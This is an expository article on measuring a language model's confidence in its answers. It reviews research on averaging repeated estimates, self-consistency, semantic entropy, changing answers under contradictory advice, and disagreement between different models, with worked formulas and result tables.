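In 2008, the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, then asked the same questions again. The average of each person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger when the second guess came after a delay. Vul and Pashler reasoned that the delay made the second guess more independent of the first.

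In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig looked for a way to get this benefit without the wait. They had 101 students at the University of Basel date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, without telling them they would do it again. In the second round, 51 of the students dated the events once more. The other 50 saw their earlier estimates and followed four steps: assume the estimate is wrong, think of a few reasons why, work out whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate from that perspective. The table shows how much the average of two estimates reduced the error of the first, and how often the two lay on opposite sides of the true date.

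| Estimate averaged with the first | Reduction in error (percentage points) | Pairs on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Same person, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 | 17.6% |

Simply repeating an estimate barely improved accuracy. Making a second estimate after assuming the first was wrong improved it more than half as much as getting another person's opinion. This method made 36 of the 50 students more accurate and 12 less accurate.

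The two groups also differed in other ways. Students who followed the four steps knew that only the better of their two estimates would count towards a prize, which may have encouraged bolder second guesses. To check this, Herzog and Hertwig gave the same incentive to a new group of 50 who repeated the task without the steps, and the gain was still only 0.7 points. The students who followed the steps were also shown their first estimates, while those who repeated the task weren't. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge in a later paper, *Think Twice and Then* (2014), that this confounds the instruction with the display of the first estimate. They also refer to a published dispute with White and Antonakis about the original result.

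In the 2014 experiment, 285 students saw their own two conflicting estimates and then gave a final answer. They were more likely to combine the estimates if they had followed the four steps, and also if the estimates were far apart. Students who did something else, such as picking the estimate they thought better, were no more accurate than the plain average of the two would have been.

Whether the average beats the first estimate depends on where the second one falls. If $e_1$ is the error of the first estimate, taken as positive, and $e_2$ is the error of the second, the average is closer to the truth exactly when

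$$-3e_1<e_2<e_1$$

Suppose an event happened in 1800 and the first estimate is 1810. Averaging it with a second estimate reduces the error if the second is between 1770 and 1810. If the first estimate is 1801, the second must be between 1797 and 1801 to reduce the error.

This range shrinks as the first estimate improves, which is a problem for factual questions that a model can answer exactly. A model that correctly dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066 and is then told to assume this is wrong might offer 1070, and the average of 1068 is worse than the first answer. The instruction would also have caused the four-year gap, so the gap would not measure the model's knowledge. The students' first estimates were off by about 130 years, which left a lot of room for improvement, so their results don't show that the four steps would help a model whose answers are mostly exact.

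### What the gap can reveal

Let $y$ be the true value and let the two estimates be $x_1=y+B+\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2=y+B+\varepsilon_2$. The bias $B$ is an error that both estimates share. The random errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have an average of zero, a standard deviation of $S$ and a correlation of $R$. The average of the two estimates then has a mean squared error of

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-y\right)^2\right]=B^2+\frac{S^2(1+R)}{2}$$

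When one estimate is subtracted from the other, the bias cancels, which leaves an expected squared gap of

$$\mathbb E\left[(x_1-x_2)^2\right]=2S^2(1-R)$$

Since $B$ doesn't appear in the second formula, two estimates can agree closely and both be far from the truth. The table gives three cases with the same typical gap, where "typical" means the square root of the expected square.

| Bias $B$ | Random error $S$ | Correlation $R$ | Typical gap | Typical error of the average |
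|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 21.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.98 | 10 | 49.7 |

The last row shows that random errors can be a problem as well as bias. Even large ones produce a small gap if they are nearly the same in both estimates.

The gap does measure something exactly, namely the benefit of averaging. For any two estimates,

$$\frac{(x_1-y)^2+(x_2-y)^2}{2}-\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

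In the first two rows of the table, the expected squared gap is 100, so averaging removes 25 from the expected squared error. That leaves 75 in the first case and 475 in the second. The gap doesn't indicate which case applies. A single gap is also a noisy measurement. If the random errors are normally distributed and the typical gap is 10, about 8% of pairs of estimates will agree to within 1.

Herzog and Hertwig's data suggest that shared error is large in people. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero over all the events, two estimates with correlation $R$ fall on opposite sides of the truth with probability

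$$\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}$$

The rates of 7.9%, 13.6% and 17.6% then correspond to correlations of about 0.97, 0.91 and 0.85. Even two different people's estimates shared most of their error, perhaps because people who know little about an event place it near the middle of the period.

A language model that answers a question in two separate conversations draws both answers independently from the same distribution. For that question, the random errors are uncorrelated, and everything the answers have in common is bias. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers and $b$ is its bias on the question, the average of $n$ answers has a mean squared error of

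$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More answers reduce only the second term. With $b=20$ and $\sigma=10$, the error falls from 500 for one answer to about 403 for 30, and it cannot fall below 400.

The gap between a model's two estimates could still be useful if the model's answers vary more on questions where its bias is larger. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers and, if it holds, fit a mapping from gaps to expected errors. The mapping will fail on questions where a common misconception makes the model give the same wrong answer every time.

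### The median of repeated guesses

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested whether combining many guesses from one model improves accuracy. They gave ten models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, three sets of questions. In the first, the models estimated how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a measuring cup. In the second, they estimated quantities in 2024, such as Ford's vehicle sales, and in the third, Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each American state. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question 30 times at a temperature of 1.

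The researchers compared the median of the 30 guesses with their mean, the most frequent guess, and a single answer at temperature zero. They measured the error as a fraction of the true value, $|\hat y-y|/y$. The table shows the average errors for four of the models and for a group of people on the container questions.

| Source of the guesses | Median | Most frequent | Mean | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
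| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.16 |

The median was the best method, or tied for best, on all three sets. It also needed fewer samples. On the questions about 2024 and the election, the median of five guesses was more accurate than the most frequent guess out of 30. The mean did badly because one wild guess can dominate it. If 29 guesses are 100 and one is a million, the mean is 33,430, but the median is still 100.

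The error measure makes some of these figures look better than they are. A model that answered zero to every question would have an average error of 1.00, the same as GPT-4's median. The error on an underestimate can't exceed 1, but the error on an overestimate has no limit, so the measure favours methods that avoid high guesses. This probably exaggerates the advantage of the median over the mean.

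Taking the median of the election forecasts did not remove their shared bias. The median forecasts were the most accurate in the comparison, but they still favoured the Democrats overall. When Chuang and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 2025 German election, the models were less accurate and the median helped less consistently.

The study measures how accurate the median is, not how well the spread of the guesses indicates its error. The derivation above suggests caution about using the spread. Suppose a model's guesses have a standard deviation of 10 and a bias of 20. About 68% of the guesses will lie within 10 of their median, but with 30 guesses, the chance that the median is within 10 of the truth is close to zero. Direct evidence would require comparing the spread of the guesses with the error of the median over many factual questions.

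### Several estimates in one reply

Repeated sampling multiplies the cost. A cheaper option is to ask for several estimates in one reply. The Top-K prompt does this with rival answers, but a model can also give several estimates of one probability. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked for five estimates of the probability that a statement is true, each with a weight for how likely that estimate is. The combined probability is the weighted mean

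$$M=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_kp_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k}$$

Estimates of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 have a weighted mean $M$ of 79.5%. If the weights are the model's probabilities for the five estimates, $M$ should equal the single probability that the model would have stated if asked directly. The spread of the estimates would then be the only new information.

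Jhang's questions were about everyday scenes. A model read a description of a photograph and gave the probability that a further statement about it was true. In a separate request, the model read the same description plus a sentence that people had written to make the statement more or less likely. Jhang measured how far the probability moved in the intended direction and how often it was extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%). The study covered 15 model configurations, and the table shows the three that Jhang treated as primary.

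| Model | Extreme values: one estimate | Extreme values: five estimates | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for five estimates reduced extreme values in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. It often also reduced the response to evidence, though only slightly in many of the larger models. The weighted mean therefore isn't the same quantity as the probability stated directly, although the two would be the same for a perfectly consistent forecaster.

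Averaging explains part of the lost movement, because the mean of scattered estimates tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale than the best estimate does. When Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, Qwen3-8B lost 4.6 points of movement instead of 7.9. This did not help OLMo-2, so its individual estimates must have responded less well to the evidence. When OLMo-2 gave five estimates, sentences written to make a statement more likely lowered its probability in 41% of cases, compared with 17% when it gave one.

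Fewer extreme values are an improvement only if the extreme values were wrong. If a statement is almost certain, 97% is a better report than 80%. The dataset records which way each sentence should move the probability, but not the right probability before or after it, so Jhang makes no claim about how large the movement should have been. For factual questions, one could ask for five estimates of the probability that an answer is right and compare their weighted mean with the observed accuracy, which Jhang's experiment doesn't do.

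Some evidence suggests that the spread carries information. In several models, the five estimates were closer together when the prompt presented the additional sentence as something the reader had learned, and further apart when it began with "Someone said that". This is the expected pattern, since an unreliable source should leave more room for doubt. But a model writes the five estimates one after another, with the earlier ones in its context, so it may just space its numbers around the first. Jhang therefore warns against equating these estimates with the separate guesses in the human experiments.

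Another option is to ask the model for the confidence itself a second time, in a separate request. Jhang cites an experiment by Litvinova and colleagues (2020), in which people made a series of choices between two alternatives and rated their confidence twice. Averaging the two ratings improved the accuracy of their confidence more than taking the higher one did. Here too, averaging does not remove a bias that both reports share. If both are 15 points too high, their average is also 15 points too high.

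### A second answer after a challenge

Users often get a second answer by objecting to the first. It seems natural to treat a model that sticks to its answer as confident and one that gives in as unsure. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested what makes a model change its mind. (Kumaran also led the 2026 study of activations in Gemma 3 27B.)

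Most of the results are for a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. It chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then received advice from a fictitious second language model. The prompt stated how accurate this adviser was, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, contradicted it or was blank. The prompt showed Gemma its earlier answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with a placeholder in the other half. The researchers took Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, after temperature scaling on 40,000 questions.

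Seeing its own answer made Gemma much less likely to change it. Averaged over all types of advice, Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. With contradictory advice, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new evidence.

Simple copying doesn't explain all of this. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, the model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own. The model was therefore rereading the question, although it still kept many plainly wrong answers.

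To see how much contradictory advice ought to matter, suppose the model's confidence in its answer is $c$ and the adviser is right with probability $a$. By Bayes' rule, the confidence after contradictory advice should be

$$c'=\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a)+(1-c)a}$$

With $c=0.8$ and $a=0.7$, this is about 0.63, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should switch only if $c$ is less than $a$. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when it couldn't see its earlier answer. The last column gives the initial confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

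| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the advice was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two options, yet it usually overturned answers in which Gemma had a confidence of 0.7. Overall, contradictory advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would have, while agreeing advice moved it only about 10% too far. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick with answers they could see. Kumaran and colleagues found that the same two tendencies described behaviour in a second domain.

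How well a second answer measures confidence therefore depends on how it was obtained. When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer, so repeating the question this way would have revealed nothing about its confidence. When it couldn't see its first answer and the advice was blank, it changed its answer steadily less often as its initial confidence rose. This second method is informative, but it is little more than sampling a new answer to a slightly different prompt.

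Contradictory advice could in principle measure a model's confidence more finely. One could raise the adviser's stated accuracy until the model switches its answer, much as economists vary the contents of an urn until a person is indifferent between two bets. The switching points in the table show that the result would need correction, since a switch at 60% would correspond to a confidence of about 0.92 in Gemma. The method would also be coarse, because advice with a stated accuracy of 70% or less already overturned most answers with a confidence below 0.96.

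A bare "Are you sure?" is harder to interpret than the advice in this experiment because it has no stated accuracy. Users may ask it more often when an answer is wrong. If they do, a model should lower its confidence somewhat when asked. Whether changing the answer is an overreaction depends on how often the question follows wrong answers.

### Predicting two answers together

So far, the dependence of one answer on another has been a nuisance. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned it into a measure of ignorance. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another always lands the same way up, but nobody has told the model which way. In both cases, the right probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. The difference appears when the model predicts two tosses of the same coin:

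| | Known to be fair | Always the same unknown way |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of heads after seeing one head | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of two heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Seeing the first toss tells the model all it needs to predict the second toss of the other coin, but doesn't improve its prediction for the fair coin. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who looks at a neighbour's paper. An expert doesn't benefit from looking, so how much the model's second prediction improves after it sees a first answer measures what it didn't know.

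The same reasoning gives a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a reliable source gives the answer $y$ to a question. Suppose the model can't distinguish this question from others that have different values of $p$. A calibrated model will then give a single answer $y$ the average probability $\mathbb E[p]$. Two independent answers from the source to the same question are both $y$ with probability $p^2$, so the calibrated probability of the pair is $\mathbb E[p^2]$. The difference between the probability of the pair and the square of the single probability is therefore

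$$\Pr(y,y)-\Pr(y)^2=\mathbb E[p^2]-\mathbb E[p]^2=\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

This variance is 0 for the fair coin. For the other coin it is 0.25, which is correct because the true probability of heads is either 0 or 1, and so always differs from 0.5 by 0.5.

Johnson and colleagues also define a confidence score for a single answer, which is the ratio of its probability before and after the model has seen the same answer from the source:

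$$C(y)=\frac{\Pr(y)}{\Pr(y\mid y)}$$

If the model is calibrated on pairs, the probability that the source would never give the answer $y$ is at most $1-C(y)$, so the score $C(y)$ does more than rank answers. Heads scores 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other coin, which gives bounds of 0 and 0.5.

The score also distinguishes the question about Jupiter's moons from the one about the obscure treaty, which no method based on answer frequencies can do. If a model has learned the moons' names and gives Io a probability of 0.3, adding one expert's answer of Io to its input doesn't change the probability that the next expert will also say Io, so $C=1$. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to one possible year for the treaty, adding an expert's answer of that year raises the probability to nearly 1, so $C$ is about 0.3.

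The probability of choosing a particular wording cancels in the same way. Suppose an expert who knows that a certain digit of π is 6 says "That is the number 6" with probability 0.2 and otherwise says something else that is true. A model that knows the digit gives the sentence a probability of 0.2 whether or not it has seen a first answer, so $C=1$. A model that considers all ten digits equally likely gives it 0.02 at first and 0.2 after seeing it once, so $C=0.1$. This matches the one-in-ten chance that the digit is 6, without anyone having to group the sentences by meaning.

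To get such predictions, the researchers train the model on questions with two independent answers from the source, such as two human experts, and have it predict both. They tested this on photographs that more than 50 people had labelled. Models had to predict the share of people who chose each label and estimate the squared error of that prediction. The calibration error of these estimates was 0.009 for the best model trained on pairs and 0.039 for an ensemble of eight ordinary networks. On a harder version of the task, the errors were 0.011 and 0.134.

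The test closest to factual questions used statements about the digits of π. A small language model with 19 million parameters learned from pairs of true statements and then produced 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally a little below the limit of $1-C$. Selecting statements by this score resulted in a rate of false statements similar to or lower than the rates from selecting by token probability or by grouping repeated answers. The calibration wasn't perfect, since some scores exceeded 1, the maximum for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements scored around 10,000.

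These statements were synthetic and came from a source that never errs. The guarantee is relative to the source, not to the truth. If both human experts repeat the same misconception, a model trained on their answers will learn to predict agreement and give the misconception a score of 1. This is the shared bias $B$ again, now in the training data. Johnson and colleagues also didn't test a general-purpose language model on ordinary factual questions.

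Sampling twice from an ordinary model cannot replace this training because answers from separate conversations are independent. Both coins would produce two heads in 25% of the runs. The first answer can influence the second only if both appear in the same context. One could put an answer in an existing model's prompt, attribute it to an expert and measure how much the probability of that answer rises. But models may also repeat an answer simply because it is in the context, as Gemma's increased confidence in its own visible answers suggests.

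Questions with several known answers offer a partial check. If a model can list Jupiter's large moons without error, seeing Io in the prompt shouldn't make Io more likely as the next expert's answer. Any increase would measure the model's tendency to repeat an answer it has seen, and researchers could compare it with the increase on questions where the model might not know the answer. This comparison assumes that the tendency is equally strong on both kinds of question. That may not be true, since Gemma changed its answer in response to contradictory advice much more readily when its confidence was low.

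## Measuring agreement among repeated answers and among models

Averaging works only for numerical answers, not for names such as Vienna and Salzburg. For other factual questions, researchers ask the same question several times in separate conversations and calculate the share of answers that agree, which they call self-consistency. Wang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 to improve accuracy by returning the majority answer. Researchers later used the size of the majority as a confidence score.

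### Counting answers that mean the same thing

Suppose we ask a model ten times where a minor composer was born. It replies "Vienna" four times, "It was Vienna" twice, "He was born in Vienna" once, "Salzburg" twice and "Graz" once. The most frequent string has a share of only 0.4. If we group the answers by meaning, the largest group has seven members, and the self-consistency is

$$\hat s=\frac{\max_g n_g}{n}=\frac{7}{10}=0.7$$

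where $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$ and $n$ is the number of samples.

We can also score an answer that isn't the most frequent one. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) takes a main answer, samples $K$ more and computes the share of all $K+1$ that match the main answer. The main answer always matches itself, so if it is "Graz" and none of nine sampled answers match, "Graz" still scores 0.1.

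Grouping requires a test of whether two answers mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in one group if each entails the other, and use a language model or a smaller specialized model to decide this. They then compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy:

$$SE=-\sum_g p(g)\ln p(g)$$

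Here $p(g)$ comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the group or, if these aren't available, is the group's share of the samples. In the example, the semantic entropy is 0.80, while the entropy over the five different strings is 1.47. If all ten replies had given Vienna as the answer, each in different words, the entropy over strings would be 2.30 and semantic entropy would be 0. Semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide. A 7–3 split and a 7–1–1–1 split have the same self-consistency, but their semantic entropies are 0.61 and 0.94.

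Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five datasets, four of them factual, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. Semantic entropy computed only from the share of answers with each meaning did about as well as the version that used token probabilities. These results cover only discrimination, and an entropy isn't a probability of being correct. The models were small or old by current standards, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

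The grouping can itself cause errors. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Sampling error and cost

A share estimated from ten answers is imprecise. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10}}\approx0.14$$

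and an exact 95% interval for seven out of ten runs from 0.35 to 0.93. Halving the standard error takes 40 answers. Even ten identical answers leave some doubt, since a model that gives its favourite answer only 74% of the time will produce ten in a row on about 5% of occasions.

The share of the largest group is also biased upwards, because the same samples are used to choose the answer and to score it. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the larger group among ten samples has an expected share of 0.62 rather than 0.5. Choosing the answer with five samples and scoring it with another five removes this bias. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) compares the two procedures and proves that separate samples give a smaller calibration error on hard questions. Its experiments with five commercial models support this.

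Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Checking every pair for entailment in both directions takes another 90 comparisons, although comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) consider the compute for these comparisons negligible because entailment models are much smaller than the models that write the answers.

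### Agreement on a wrong answer

As the number of samples grows, self-consistency approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is true. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia on 97% of runs has a self-consistency of about 0.97. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run.

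In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 130 questions five times each, changing only the random sampling between runs. They computed the entropy of the answers, which they call answer instability. The questions covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and instructions such as writing a sentence without digits.

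| Five answers | Cases | Wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Not all the same | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Agreement helped distinguish correct answers from errors, but in 40 of the 101 errors all five answers were identical. Knowing only whether all five agreed would give an AUROC of about 0.76 on these pooled cases. More samples would reveal disagreement in some of the 40, since a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will repeat it five times in a row 59% of the time. The AUROCs for the individual models ranged from 0.643 to 0.799. Semantic entropy, the baseline, did about equally well, but the two measures are practically identical on tasks with such short answers. Arana and colleagues didn't report a calibration error.

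High agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are harder. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Mean self-consistency | Majority answer right | ECE | Error rate when at least 80% agree |
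|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The largest model's repeated answers agreed most often, but it was no more accurate than the mini version. In every row, the expected calibration error (ECE) almost exactly equals mean self-consistency minus accuracy, so the self-consistency scores must have been too high at nearly every level. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from the model's bias towards certain positions in the list, not from knowledge.

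The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which versions of the models they used. Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions and recorded the model versions. The larger model was again more consistent at the same accuracy, but the difference in calibration wasn't statistically significant. These questions also test reasoning more than recall, so the error rates don't apply to simple factual questions.

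Chen and Mueller try to catch consistent errors by also asking the model whether its answer is correct. Their score is

$$C=0.7\,O+0.3\,S$$

where $O$ measures agreement among five further answers and $S$ is the model's verdict on its own answer, from 0 to 1. With these weights, the verdict has limited influence. If all the answers agree and the model then calls its answer incorrect every time, the score is still 0.7.

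### Rewording the question

A model may repeatedly give a wrong answer to one wording of a question but answer another wording correctly. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called DiverseAgentEntropy. The model first writes new questions that depend on the same fact. If the original question is which cancer kills the most women in the United States, the new ones include which organ that cancer affects and what its most common symptom is. Five copies of the model, called agents, then each answer a different question: the original, a paraphrase, or one of three that approach the fact from a different angle.

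Next, each agent sees the question and reply of an agent that disagrees with it, and decides whether to change its own answer. After several rounds, the agents' final answers to the original question count as votes. Agents that changed their answers less often get more weight:

$$w_j=\frac{R-r_j+1}{\sum_i(R-r_i+1)}$$

Here $R$ is the number of rounds and $r_j$ is the number in which agent $j$ changed its answer. Suppose that, over two rounds, three agents never change their answer, a fourth changes once and a fifth changes twice. Their weights are 3/12, 3/12, 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12. If the first three say lung cancer and the other two say breast cancer, lung cancer gets 0.75 of the vote instead of 0.6. The uncertainty score is the entropy of these weighted shares.

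Feng and colleagues compared this with the semantic entropy of five answers to the original question. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Questions | Claude 3 Sonnet: semantic entropy | Claude 3 Sonnet: DiverseAgentEntropy | Llama 3 70B: semantic entropy | Llama 3 70B: DiverseAgentEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, popular subjects | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| PopQA, less popular subjects | 0.887 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
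| FreshQA | 0.694 | 0.836 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| FalseQA (false assumptions) | 0.753 | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| All | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

They describe their method as better calibrated, but these figures measure only discrimination. The method needs about 25 calls to the model per question, compared with six for semantic entropy, and they didn't test semantic entropy with 25 answers. Rewording the question without discussion had mixed results. When Claude answered five paraphrases of a question and abstained unless a majority agreed, 81.5% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 82.3% when it answered the original question five times. For Llama, paraphrasing raised this figure from 79.4% to 81.8%, but it also abstained more often.

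Some errors seemed to come from the wording. On questions where all five agents eventually agreed on the correct answer, between 11% and 33% of the first answers were wrong, depending on the model and dataset. These figures cover only questions where the discussion succeeded, so they don't measure how often it succeeds.

Discussion can also produce agreement on a falsehood. In a pilot with 50 questions that rested on false assumptions, the agents converged on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and on a wrong answer in 10%, and kept disagreeing in the rest. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between separate answers, because a model may change its answer just because another model disagrees, as Gemma 3 12B often did when it received contradictory advice. Rewording a question also can't expose a false belief if the model gives the same wrong answer to every version. This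 may be why both models had their lowest AUROCs on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

### Comparing different models

A different model may not share the false belief. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the answers of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They measured the similarity of two answers with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For the model under test, they compute

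$$A=1-\text{mean similarity among its own answers}$$

$$T=1-\text{mean similarity between its answers and the pool's}$$

They call $A$ aleatoric uncertainty, $T-A$ epistemic uncertainty and $T$ total uncertainty. A model's answers also vary when it lacks knowledge, so $A$ isn't purely aleatoric in the sense used earlier. $T$ measures only how much the model's answers differ from those of the pool, because $A$ cancels when the two kinds of uncertainty are added. Suppose similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise. If a model always says Sydney and 30% of the pool's answers are Sydney, then $A=0$ and $T=0.7$.

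The tests covered ten tasks, including translation and summarization, with 100 prompts each. Both scores used ten answers per question. The table shows the AUROCs for five of the question-answering datasets, averaged over the five models.

| Questions | $A$: ten answers from one model | $T$: two answers from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| NQ-Open | 0.676 | 0.727 |
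| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.753 |
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.557 |

On SimpleQA, $T$ raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement between models also helped where self-consistency fails. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers were most alike, its wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than its right answers did.

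Hamidieh and colleagues also varied the number of samples on TriviaQA. Sampling twenty answers from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, only slightly more than the 0.74 from five answers. Sampling one answer from each of five models gave 0.89. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the advantage of $T$ with ten answers was about 0.12 in this comparison but 0.04 in the table above, on the same dataset. An AUROC from 100 questions also has a standard error of about 0.045. As in Feng's study, "calibration" here refers to ranking, and nobody checked whether a disagreement of 0.7 corresponds to any particular error rate.

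Generating ten answers takes about as much computation with five models as with one, but on a single graphics processor, loading the extra models raised the total time from 244 to 392 seconds. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that choosing models trained by different companies worked better than more complex ways of selecting them.

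The method works best when models give the same answer if they are right and different answers if they are wrong. If a question has several correct answers, such as a request to name a moon of Jupiter, models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Weak models in the pool can also make the method less reliable. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama got 69% right and Mistral only 35%. For Llama, $T$ had a lower AUROC than $A$ (0.63 against 0.73), probably because the weaker models often disagreed with its correct answers.

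### When models make the same mistake

Models that learned from the same texts may also have learned the same misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement then understates the uncertainty.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options per question, random errors would match a third of the time. Two Llama models, one built from the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more on their errors. More accurate models did too, so choosing only strong models for the pool can increase its agreement on errors. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT and Claude models, which come from different companies, chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least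 for the two smaller sizes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on 95% of questions. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

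To see how much shared errors matter, let $r$ be the probability that two models are both right, $w$ the probability that both are wrong, and $c$ the probability that two wrong answers coincide. If there is only one right answer, the probability that the models are right when they agree is

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{r}{r+wc}$$

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, both are right on 49% of questions ($r=0.49$) and both are wrong on 9% ($w=0.09$). If they give the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong ($c=1/3$), an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they tend to fail on the same questions, $r$ might be 0.65 and $w$ 0.25. With $c=0.87$, an answer they agree on is then right 75% of the time, so the second model's agreement raises the probability that the first model is right by only 5 percentage points.

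*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both kinds of dependence in one measure. It samples five answers per question from each model and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. Of the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it takes the share in which both are wrong in the same way:

$$\frac{wc}{1-r}$$

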